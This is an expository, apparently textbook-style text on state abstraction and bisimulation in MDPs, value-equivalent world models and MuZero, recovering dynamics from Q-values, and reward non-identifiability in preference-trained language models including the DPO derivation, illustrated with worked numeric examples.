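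Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a framework for such cases based on MDP homomorphisms. A homomorphism maps each state s to a group φ(s) and each action a to an abstract action g(s,a), and the second map can differ from state to state. As Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, explain, the smaller MDP must satisfy two conditions for every state and action:

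- The reward for g(s,a) in the group φ(s) equals r(s,a).
- The probability of moving from φ(s) to any group under g(s,a) equals the total probability of moving from s to the states in that group under a.

In the row of cells, "left" in the first two cells and "right" in the last two both become "outwards". The first cell then merges with the last and the second with the fourth, leaving three groups in place of five cells. In the middle cell, both actions lead to the same group, so either label works. When the plan for the groups is to go "outwards", the agent moves left or right depending on its cell.

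*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking. To move the free leg forward, a walker must command the right leg when the left is on the ground, and the left leg when the right is on the ground.

### Why the values carry back

The proof that bisimulations and homomorphisms preserve values rests on one fact, which Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, expresses as a diagram that commutes. One can update values in the smaller MDP and then copy them to the original states, or copy them first and then update. The result is the same:

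1. Take any list of numbers v̂, one for each group, and give every state its group's number, so that v(s) = v̂(φ(s)).
2. Apply the Bellman update in the original MDP. For a state s and action a, it gives r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).
3. All next states in the same group have the same number, so we can add up their probabilities first. The sum becomes the total probability of moving to each group, multiplied by that group's number.
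4. In a bisimulation, the reward and these total probabilities are the same for every state in the group φ(s), and they are the reward and probabilities of the smaller MDP. The result is therefore the update of v̂ in the smaller MDP.
5. Take the maximum over actions, or the average for a policy that acts alike in grouped states. The two updates still agree.

Now let v̂ be the optimal value function of the smaller MDP. A Bellman optimality update leaves v̂ unchanged, so it also leaves the copy v̂(φ(s)) unchanged in the original MDP. The copy therefore solves the original Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V\*(s) = v̂(φ(s)) in every state. The same argument applies to the value function of any policy that acts the same way in all states of a group.

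With a homomorphism, a state's actions may have different names from its group's actions, but they give the same set of numbers in step 4, so the maximum is the same. A policy for the groups can also be used in the original problem if the agent translates the group's actions into those of the current state.

For u and w, the order of copying and updating matters. If value iteration starts from zero, u has value 5 and w has value 0 after one round. Their values become equal only in the second round, when the reward in x reaches w. Bisimilar states have equal values after every round, so they have the same best return over every horizon.

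### Measuring how different two states are

Exact equality is fragile. If staying pays 2 in state B and 2.01 in an otherwise identical copy of B, the two are no longer bisimilar. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no condition with a distance d:

d(s,t) = maxₐ [ |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γW(s,t,a) ]

Here W is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the next-state distribution of s into that of t. Since W depends on d, the formula defines d in terms of itself, much as the Bellman equation does for V. Rosas credits the construction to Ferns and colleagues. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them.

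For B and its copy, the reward differs by 0.01 at every step, so d = 0.01 + 0.9·d, which gives d = 0.1. The optimal values are 20 and 20.1, so the bound is exact here. The bound is very loose for u and w, whose values are equal. Their immediate rewards differ by 5, and x is at distance 5.56 from the end state, so d(u,w) = 5 + 0.9·5.56 = 10.

Like bisimulation, the bisimulation metric also separates states that match only after their actions are relabelled. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* constructs a different metric, under which states are at distance 0 exactly when homomorphisms group them together. It bounds differences in optimal value more tightly than bisimulation metrics do. In the row of five cells, the first and last cells are at distance 0 under this metric but at least 1 apart under the bisimulation metric.

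### How much value an approximate grouping can lose

The bound of Abel and colleagues concerns the return an agent loses by following the best plan for approximate groups. With rewards between 0 and 1, if grouped states have Q\*-values within ε of each other for every action, the agent loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

in any state. The proof has three steps:

1. The Q-values in the smaller MDP are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. Averaging over a group causes an error of at most ε, and each later step adds another error of this size, discounted.
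2. The best action for the group may look better than it is by ε/(1 − γ), and the truly best action may look worse by the same amount. A single wrong choice therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent may choose wrongly at every step. The discounted sum of these costs adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε and the largest possible return is 10. If ε = 0.005, the agent loses at most 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return. If ε is 0.05 or more, the bound is at least 10 and is therefore uninformative.

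The same paper bounds the loss when the rewards and the probabilities of moving to each group are within ε. That bound is

2ε[1 + γ(|S| − 1)]/(1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of original states. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, it is about 180,000ε, which is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006. The number of states appears because the proof allows an error of ε in the probability of moving to every group.

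Zhang avoids this factor by first adding up the differences in probability over all groups. If the total is at most ε_P and the rewards differ by at most ε_r, the value of any policy for the groups is within (ε_r + γV_max ε_P)/(1 − γ) of its true value, where V_max is the largest possible size of the return. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and both errors at 0.01, the bound is (0.01 + 0.09)/0.1 = 1.

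In experiments, grouping states approximately often reduces the plan's value much less than the bounds allow. Abel and colleagues used a discount of 0.95, for which the bound on Q\*-based groups no longer rules out any loss once ε reaches 0.025. In a ten-state chain, they could increase ε to get fewer groups without making the plan worse, and in a grid with mines the plan became only slightly worse. In a taxi task, the plan got no worse up to an ε of about 0.025, but performance then fell sharply, because merging states that matter for reaching the goal can leave the agent with no reward.

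Abel and colleagues built their groups by first solving the original MDP, which is the work that grouping is supposed to avoid. Their experiments therefore show how much compression is possible, but not how to achieve it without solving the MDP first.

They also consider grouping states in which a Boltzmann-rational agent would choose each action with similar probability. Their bound for this case also assumes, roughly, that the Q-values are of similar size. Without that assumption, the two fields at the fork could be grouped, because the advantages are 0 and −1 in both and a Boltzmann-rational agent therefore behaves identically in them. Merging them makes the planner take the wrong path.

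### Is exact grouping too strict to be useful?

A common objection to bisimulation is that few states in realistic problems satisfy it. Abel and colleagues generated random MDPs with 100 states and found no two states with identical Q\*-values, so even this looser condition allowed no merging. Rosas tested three standard tasks: finding a way through four rooms, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, and fetching a key to open a door. The table shows the size of each compressed problem as a fraction of the original number of state–action pairs.

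| Task | State–action pairs | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| Door and key | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Bisimulation doesn't compress any of the three tasks, but homomorphisms compress two of them substantially. Part of the difficulty of compressing them therefore comes from requiring fixed action names rather than exact values.

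The adaptive method compresses further by allowing errors. It assigns states and actions to groups with certain probabilities and balances two quantities. One is how much information the groups retain about the original state and action, and the other is the distortion, measured with a distance like the one above. Rosas proves that the error in the optimal values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

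The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the grouped problem, and the abstraction error measures how different the grouped states are. The agent starts with coarse groups and refines them once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. At that point, more practice with the same groups would help little.

The figures for the adaptive method were taken when its policy first became optimal. They measure effective size, calculated from the information the groups retain, whereas the bisimulation figures count groups. Unlike bisimulation, the adaptive method doesn't guarantee correct values for other policies. These experiments all used small problems with known dynamics.

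Zhao and colleagues weaken the exact conditions without allowing errors. Suppose every action in every state leads to a next state drawn from one of two distributions, k₁ and k₂, or from an equal mixture of them. They argue that a homomorphism needs at least three groups to distinguish these cases. But besides the rewards, calculating every Q-value takes only two numbers, the average value of the next state under k₁ and under k₂. If these are 10 and 20, the average under the mixture is 15, and with γ = 0.9 an action that uses the mixture is worth its reward plus 13.5.

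In general, the exact method needs as many abstract states as there are linearly independent next-state distributions. Each abstract state is a probability distribution over original states, and its value is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities. The method reduces the work of evaluating a policy, but the policy still depends on the original state, so an agent that sees only the abstract state couldn't use it.

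The condition can also be too strict. In the four-room task, there are as many independent distributions as states, so grouping doesn't reduce the number of states. On problems with 100 states, the algorithm reached the optimum when it had enough abstract states, but with 80% of that number or fewer, it oscillated and sometimes failed to reach the optimum. A second version accepts errors and maximizes a lower bound on performance. On most tasks with 3,600 to 6,400 states, it improved faster than seven other methods. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of its advantage over other grouping methods to fast matrix operations rather than better grouping. On the large four-room task, almost no method did better than ordinary policy iteration, which doesn't group states.

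### Grouping with longer actions

Another way to get larger groups is to let the planner choose skills, which are small policies that run for several steps. For u and w, suppose the only skill is to continue for two steps and accept the payment in x. Starting from u, the skill earns 5 and then 0, while starting from w, it earns 0 and then 5.56, which is worth 0.9·5.56 = 5 at the start. The skill ends in the same state with the same discounted reward either way, so a planner that chooses only between skills can treat u and w as one state.

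Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, give a general definition of this kind of grouping. States in a group must have the same skills available. From every state in a group, each skill must have the same expected discounted reward and the same probability of ending in each group, discounted by how long the skill takes. They prove that replacing the skills with longer ones, made by chaining them together, keeps any valid grouping valid and may allow larger groups. For example, a driver has to keep track of the lane when planning turn by turn, but not when the skill is "drive to the shop".

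The guarantee covers only the best policy that the skills allow. If none of the skills includes declining the payment in x, the planner doesn't need to distinguish u from w, but it also can't evaluate declining. A poor set of skills can allow large groups of states by ruling out good behaviour.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks that learned skills and state groups together. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, they limited how much information the planner's state could hold. As the limit tightened, planners with 5-step skills began to fail first and those with 20-step skills last. The 20-step planner's state held at most 56 bits, compared with 121 for the 5-step planner, but predicted the robot's position better (R² of 0.98 against 0.90) because it had discarded details such as joint velocities. Across six benchmark tasks, the method succeeded 60% of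 the time on average, while the best of six competing methods, none of which planned with a model, succeeded 71% of the time.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, group states into regions, such as the rooms of a building, so that an abstract action means crossing a region. A skill must match the smaller model's rewards and its discounted probability of reaching each neighbouring region, from every point where the agent can enter. This isn't always possible. In one of their examples, with a discount factor of 0.95, crossing a region takes 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another, which gives discounted probabilities of 0.57 and 0.34. If the smaller model's probability is 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.09, the skill is accurate enough from the first entrance but not from the second.

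If α and β are the tolerances for rewards and probabilities, the agent's return falls short of the model's promise by at most

α/(1 − γ)² + β·n/[(1 − γ)²(1 − γ̂)]

where n is the number of regions and γ̂ is the smaller model's discount. The model must also be optimistic, promising at least as much as any skill can achieve. Otherwise, a model that promised nothing would pass the test, and planning with it would be useless. With three regions, β = 0.09 and γ = 0.95, the bound is at least 108, although no return can exceed 20, so useful guarantees require much smaller tolerances.

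With zero tolerances and an optimistic model, the best plan for the regions is optimal in the original MDP. Cipollone and colleagues prove that every homomorphism, and therefore every bisimulation, is an exact grouping of this kind, and that some exact groupings aren't homomorphisms. An exact grouping shortens the planning horizon, by letting the smaller model use a lower discount factor than the original, only if crossing each region takes several steps and rewards within regions are sparse.

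## Different models of an environment that give the same values

A model can describe an environment wrongly and still give the right values, as the merged state in the previous section showed. This can happen even when the model keeps every state separate. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 10, but a model predicts that it always leads to a third state, worth 5. The average value of the next state is 5 either way, so the model gives the action the correct Q-value.

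This agreement can end when the rewards change. If new rewards raise the 10 to 20 and leave the other two values unchanged, the true average becomes 10 but the model's stays at 5. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the action is now worth 9, but only 4.5 under the model. A planner using the model would wrongly choose a safe action worth 6 instead.

### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update of v under π is the right-hand side of the policy's Bellman equation, with v in place of V^π. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. In the example, the model is value equivalent to the true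 environment for the function that assigns 0, 10 and 5 to the three states, but not for the one that assigns 0, 20 and 5.

The functions need not be the value functions of any policy. For example, value iteration produces many intermediate guesses, and a model that gives the correct update for each of them leads to the same result as the true model.

Adding a policy or a function to the sets can only rule out models, and it never rules out the true one. Suppose the model's rewards are correct and only its transition probabilities may be wrong. If it gives the right updates for two functions, it also gives them for every weighted sum of the two, so adding a function can rule out more models only if it is linearly independent of those already in the set. Similarly, if the model gives the right updates for every policy that always takes the same action, it gives them for all policies. Once the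 sets contain these policies and as many linearly independent functions as there are states, only the true model is left.

Grimm and colleagues also bound how many dimensions of freedom remain along the way. With 3 states and 2 actions, a transition model has six rows of three probabilities. Each row adds up to 1, which leaves two free numbers per row and 12 in total. For m policies that are independent in every state and k independent functions, the dimension of the set of equivalent models is at most

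|S| (|S||A| − mk)

With two policies and two functions, this is 3·(6 − 4) = 6. The proof treats all 18 probabilities as unknowns. Each combination of a policy, a function and a starting state gives one equation, so there are 12 equations, which leaves 18 − 12 = 6.

This is only an upper bound, because the count leaves out the requirement that each row add up to 1. Any model that meets this requirement gives the right average for a constant function. If one of the two functions is constant, it therefore rules out no models, and one dimension per row can remain, or 6 in total. If the constant function isn't a weighted sum of the two, the requirement adds a third independent constraint on each row, and only the true model satisfies all three.

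In the opening example, the true row of transition probabilities is (½, ½, 0). Suppose a model only has to match the true averages of the constant function and the function that assigns 0, 10 and 5 to the three states. It can then give the third state any probability t and split the rest equally between the other two, since the second function's average stays at 5. If the model must also match the average of the function that assigns 0, 20 and 5, t must be 0.

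### Learning a model for planning

Algorithms usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent can represent one. Their proof uses a restricted kind of model that can set the probability of staying in a state but must divide the rest equally among the other states. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 for staying, 0.4 for moving to a second state and 0.1 for moving to a third, and that the second state has value 10 and the others have value 0. The true expected value of the next state is 4. Maximum likelihood gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for an expected value of 2.5. The probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 give exactly 4, although they put the probability of staying at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

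They then compared the two approaches on a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and pole-balancing. In each task, an agent collected transitions by acting at random, learned a model from them and planned with it. They measured how well the resulting policy did in the real task. For value equivalence, they used one policy per action, and either value functions of random policies or functions that the agent could represent. To make the models imperfect, they limited the rank of the transition matrix or of the neural network's layers. Value equivalence specifies in advance which of a limited model's errors matter, and over 30 runs per setting it generally led to better policies than maximum likelihood, especially when the limits were tight.

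### Proper value equivalence

A model that must update every function correctly has to match the environment in every detail, including those no planner needs. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the separate set of functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. One can check this by updating each policy's true value function once in the model and seeing whether it changes. Ordinary value equivalence instead tests every policy on every function in a separate set.

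Many models can pass this weaker test, even when the set contains every policy. The test checks an action's predicted next states only through the values of policies that take the action, and those values may not vary enough to expose a mistake. Suppose a game ends on a red or a blue screen, and both give a reward of 0 forever. Every policy has a value of 0 on both screens, so a model can be completely wrong about which one appears and still pass. Under ordinary value equivalence, the function that assigns 1 to red and 0 to blue would reveal the mistake.

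Some details that look irrelevant must still be modeled correctly. Suppose a lamp affects neither rewards nor movement, but a policy goes to B when the lamp is lit and stays in A when it is dark. A model must predict the lamp correctly to give that policy the right value. In the running example, which has no lamp, the values of the four deterministic policies are varied enough that only the true model gives all four correctly.

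Every model that passes for all policies gives an optimal plan. Let π̂ be the best policy according to the model, and π\* a policy that is optimal in the environment:

1. In the model, π̂ is at least as good as π\*, since it is the best policy there.
2. The model gives both policies their true values.
3. In the environment, π̂ is therefore also at least as good as π\*, so it is optimal.

The argument works even if the model gives correct values only for deterministic policies, because both π̂ and π\* can be deterministic. More models meet this weaker condition. Suppose that in state C, working gives a reward of 1 and leads to D, while resting gives 0 and leaves the agent in C. In D, the only action gives 1 and leads back to C. A faulty model predicts that working leaves the agent in C. If the agent always works in C, it earns 1 at every step in both the environment and the model, so both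 states are worth 10. If it always rests in C, then C is worth 0 and D is worth 1 in both. But if it works or rests with equal probability, the model gives C a value of 5, while its true value is about 6.6 because working also leads to the reward in D.

Dropping even one deterministic policy removes the guarantee. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it enough that the planner chooses another.

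Grimm and colleagues checked these results in a four-room maze with random transitions. They trained six sets of 120 models for 500,000 steps. Five sets had to match the environment's result after 1, 30, 40, 50 or 60 Bellman updates of any function, and the sixth had to give the correct value functions. As the required number of updates increased, the trained models differed more from one another, and the region of models that led to optimal plans grew. One model with correct value functions included many diagonal moves, which are impossible in the real maze. When the researchers limited the models' rank, plans were better if the models had to be right only about deterministic policies.

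### MuZero

The best-known system that learns a model of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed at the AI laboratory DeepMind. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search but doesn't know the rules of the game, so it has to search in a learned model. The model consists of three functions, trained together:

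- **Representation** turns the past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction** takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy.

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, encodes its first position and runs the model forward for K = 5 steps with the actions that it really took. The loss is

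Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to K and the last term discourages large network weights θ. The target for the reward is the reward MuZero observed, and the target for the policy is the one the search recommended. In Atari games, the target for the value is the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the search's discounted estimate of what follows. In board games, it is the final result.

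This loss does not require a hidden state to resemble a real one or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the previous best system, which had no model and used almost twice as much experience.

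Grimm and colleagues show why a small loss implies nearly correct values for MuZero's own policy π. Let v be the network's value estimate and v_π the true value function. Let Tⁿ denote n Bellman updates in the environment and T̃ᴷ denote K updates in the model, both under π. Grimm and colleagues bound the distance between v_π and T̃ᴷv_π, which is zero only if π has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

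1. At k = 0, the value error compares v with a target whose average is Tⁿv. Each update brings a function closer to v_π by a factor of at least γ, so v is within ‖v − Tⁿv‖/(1 − γⁿ) of v_π. A small error here means that v is nearly correct.
2. At k = K, the value error compares the model's prediction after K steps with the target from the position that MuZero really reached. Together with the reward errors along the way, this bounds the distance between T̃ᴷv and Tᴷ⁺ⁿv.
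3. Since v is close to v_π, T̃ᴷv is close to T̃ᴷv_π and Tᴷ⁺ⁿv is close to v_π. So v_π and T̃ᴷv_π are close to each other.

The squared distance is at most a constant times the expected loss. The derivation simplifies MuZero by using squared errors throughout and replacing the search's value estimates with the network's. It also assumes that the largest value error is at most a fixed multiple of the average one.

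The bound also applies only to the current policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored MuZero's past policies and value functions during training and added a loss for predicting those values. Over 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, this version had a higher median score than unmodified MuZero, an improvement they describe as small but significant.

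### When a value-based loss prefers the wrong model

A small loss guarantees a small error, but the model with the smallest loss need not have the smallest error. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that this is a problem for models that predict random transitions. To compute the loss, such an agent draws a next state from the model and compares its value with that of the state it really reached. The average squared difference is

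(difference in average value)² + variance in the model + variance in the environment

The last term is the same for every model, but the middle term penalizes a model for predicting randomness, even when the randomness is real. Suppose the next state has value 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 6.

| Model | Average value | Squared error of the average | Variance in the model | Variance in the environment | Loss |
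|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 6 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Always the state worth 10 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| Always a state worth 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The model that always predicts 10 has a lower loss than the correct model, even though its average is off by 4. A learner that chose between the two by minimizing this loss would pick the wrong one, however much data it had. Voelcker and colleagues call a loss uncalibrated if minimizing it can lead to a wrong answer when a right one is available.

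The correction is to subtract the variance in the model from the loss. An agent usually can't return to the same real state for a second sample, but it can sample its own model any number of times, and two samples are enough to estimate the variance. In the example, the corrected loss is 24 for both models with the right average and 40 for the other model.

MuZero's loss also trains the value estimates, and the problem remains there even with a perfect model. When the model draws the state worth 10, the training target comes from the state the agent really reached, which is a separate draw, so the target is 10 only 60% of the time and averages 6. The target also averages 6 when the model draws the state worth 0, so training pulls both estimates towards 6. Subtracting the variance stops this, but then any two estimates with the right average, such as 6 and 6 or 10 and 0, fit equally well.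 Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and learning values with an ordinary method that compares each real state with what follows it.

Deterministic models don't have this problem, because their variance is zero. They can also be good enough for random environments if some state has the required average value, as the last row of the table shows. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a state exists if the states form a connected space and the value function and dynamics are continuous. This supports the common practice of using deterministic models, though it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the right one.

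In tests on 1,000 small random MDPs with a fixed policy, the correction made no difference when transitions were nearly deterministic. When transitions were more random, the corrected loss for the model gave the most accurate values, ahead of both the uncorrected losses and a standard likelihood-based loss. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in the near-deterministic problems, because the models started out very random.

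The results were less uniform on seven harder tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss for the humanoids but made little difference for the dogs. A deterministic model did best for the humanoids, but random models did better for the dogs, even though the simulator is deterministic. Losses that trained only the model did better than those that also trained the values.

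### What MuZero's model learns

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on pole-balancing, 30 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The environments and the model were all deterministic, so variance could not distort the loss. For many states, they compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

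For MuZero's own policy, the predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon MuZero had trained on, which was five or ten steps. In tests of every possible sequence of eight actions in pole-balancing and of four actions in the other tasks, the predictions were less accurate for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later, except in Breakout, where the horizon may have been too short to show a difference.

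This limits how much planning can improve a policy, because planning can't identify a better policy if the model misestimates that policy's value. To measure the effect, He and colleagues ran MuZero's search with the model alone, without the learned values. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions to which its policy network assigns high probability. When they removed this guidance as well, the search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout, and did much worse in pole-balancing than a search with the true dynamics. With the guidance restored, planning improved slightly on the policy network in pole-balancing and the landing task, and not at all in Breakout.

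The guidance therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' original experiments, more search kept helping in Go, where the learned model was as useful as the true rules even with about 100 times the thinking time used in training. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and the policy network played well with almost no search. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that MuZero succeeds partly because the model helps its network represent values and policies, and not because the model can evaluate arbitrary plans.

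### Recovering the dynamics from Q-values

Q-values for several rewards may determine the dynamics even when Q-values for one reward do not. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has learned Q-values for several known rewards, each of which depends on the next state. For each reward, Q(s,a) is the average of r(s′) + γV(s′) over next states. If the dynamics are deterministic, an observer can identify the next state by finding the one where this sum equals Q(s,a). A single reward is enough unless two states have the same sum, which almost never happens with randomly chosen rewards. Equal sums are common in practice, though. In a maze with one goal, all states at the same distance from the goal have the same value.

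If the dynamics are random, each reward gives one linear equation for each row of probabilities. For almost any choice of rewards, the observer can solve these equations if there are as many rewards as states. In the opening example, the observer can't distinguish the true row from the model's using a Q-value based on 0, 10 and 5, but can do so with a second reward that raises the 10 to 20.

Knowing the Q-values for more policies can't always replace knowing them for more rewards. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct environments whose dynamics an observer can't determine from the Q-values for a single reward, even with those of every policy at every discount.

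They also recovered models from trained neural networks by adjusting each model until it satisfied the Bellman equation for the agent's Q-values. One agent had learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal on new goals, including reaching a joint velocity, although none of the original rewards depended on velocity. In a second task, driving a car up a hill, one agent trained on positions and another on velocities. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model.

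The theory doesn't guarantee such accuracy from four goals in a continuous environment. The results also concern agents with several goals, so they don't conflict with the finding of errors in MuZero, which trains on one reward at a time.

### How far optimal actions determine the dynamics

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what remains open if an observer sees no Q-values at all, only the optimal actions, but sees them for every possible reward. Suppose first that rewards can depend on the state and action. Two sets of dynamics P and P′ then have the same optimal actions for every reward exactly when

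P′(s,a) = [ P(s,a) + (L_s − I_s)/γ ] L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each add up to 1. Here P(s,a) is the row of next-state probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and L_s and I_s are the rows for state s. The same L must work for every state and action, and it converts every policy's values under P into its values under P′.

The proof uses pure potential-shaping rewards. For any function v, the reward v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) makes every action optimal under P, with v as the optimal value function. If P′ has the same optimal actions, every action must also be optimal under P′. The reward is therefore pure shaping under P′ too, but possibly with a different value function w. Since w depends linearly on v, w = Lv for some matrix L, and rearranging gives the formula.

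In the running example, where every move is certain, no other dynamics satisfy this condition. Suppose instead that each action has its intended effect 80% of the time and otherwise leads to the other state. The table compares this with dynamics in which every action is 10 percentage points more likely to lead to B.

| State | Action | Chance of B, first dynamics | Chance of B, second dynamics | Advantage under both |
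|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 20% | 30% | −0.08 |
| A | go | 80% | 90% | 0 |
| B | stay | 80% | 90% | 0 |
| B | go | 20% | 30% | −3.08 |

V\* is 14.4 in A and 16.4 in B under the first dynamics, and 16.2 in A and 18.2 in B under the second. Both values rise by 1.8 because the agent ends up in B more often whatever it does. Its choices make the same difference as before, so the advantages don't change. The advantages also stay the same under any other reward that depends only on the state and action.

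Batra proves that advantages always agree in this way for every policy, not just the optimal one. The optimal actions for a single reward determine only which advantages are zero, but knowing them for every reward determines the exact size of every advantage. This still leaves part of the dynamics undetermined. With n states, m actions in each state, and all transition probabilities positive, the possible dynamics have mn(n − 1) dimensions, of which n(n − 1) are undetermined. For 3 states and 2 actions, that is 6 of the 12 dimensions.

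Rewards that depend on the next state reveal many more differences between models. Suppose staying in A gives a reward of 4 if the agent ends up in B and −1 if it remains in A, and all other rewards are 0. Under the first dynamics in the table, the average reward for staying is 0.2·4 − 0.8·1 = 0, so every action is optimal. Under the second it is 0.3·4 − 0.7·1 = 0.5, so the agent should stay in A. A test of this kind exists for any difference in a state with at least two actions. A difference in a state with only one action can remain hidden only in exceptional cases, such as when no choice elsewhere affects how often the agent visits that state.

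Optimal actions reveal the least about the environment when rewards depend only on the current state. With two states, the agent gets the most reward by being in the higher-reward state as often as possible, so its optimal actions show which action is more likely to lead there, but not how much more likely.

These results require the optimal actions for every reward in the class, but ordinary data cover only a few tasks and one chosen action per visited state. Batra leaves open how much a finite set of well-chosen rewards could reveal about the dynamics, and how close two sets of dynamics must be if their optimal actions agree only approximately.

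## Reward ambiguity in language models trained on preferences

Developers often finish training a language model with feedback on its answers. People, or other models in their place, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, and train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In the simplest description, each prompt x is a state, each complete answer y is an action, and the task ends after one step.

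### Scores without a zero point

The usual assumption is that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is the earlier rule for comparing fragments with β = 1. A person then prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp[r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁)]). Unlike with fragments, nobody compares an answer with an empty one worth 0, so only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give a preference of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, in general, adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability the same. A thousand prompts therefore leave a thousand free constants, and more comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't remove any of them.

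The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores is harmless when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. It is also harmless when a developer compares two models' average scores on the same prompts, because the constants shift both averages equally. But because the constant can differ between prompts, a rule such as "discard every answer that scores below 50" could discard both answers to one prompt and keep both answers to another, even if people preferred one answer to the other 73% of the time for each prompt. For the same reason, a lower average on medical prompts than on coding prompts doesn't show that the medical answers are worse.

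Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero for each prompt. This selects one of the equivalent reward functions but adds no information, so the average is zero even if every available answer to a question is bad. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggests asking people to compare answers to different prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which improves the annotations. If the Bradley–Terry model also held for these comparisons, enough of them would determine the prompts' constants relative to one another, leaving a single undetermined constant for the whole reward function.

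### Direct preference optimization as a choice of representative

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this freedom to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They started from the usual training objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers π produces, and it grows as π moves away from the reference. In this section, β is the weight of the KL penalty, which was 1/β in the earlier sections.

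1. For each prompt, define π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π_r). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical models, so π_r is the unique optimum.
3. Taking logarithms in step 1 gives r(x,y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
4. The last term depends only on the prompt, so removing it changes no preference and leaves the same optimal model.

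Every reward class therefore contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). It is unique because the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers to each prompt must be 1, and adding a nonzero constant c to the rewards for a prompt would multiply that average by exp(c/β).

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with scores of 2 and 1, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Then log Z is 1.62, and the representative scores are 0.38 and −0.62. The optimal model gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and log(0.73/0.5) is 0.38, which matches the first representative score. Original scores of 102 and 101 would give the same representative scores.

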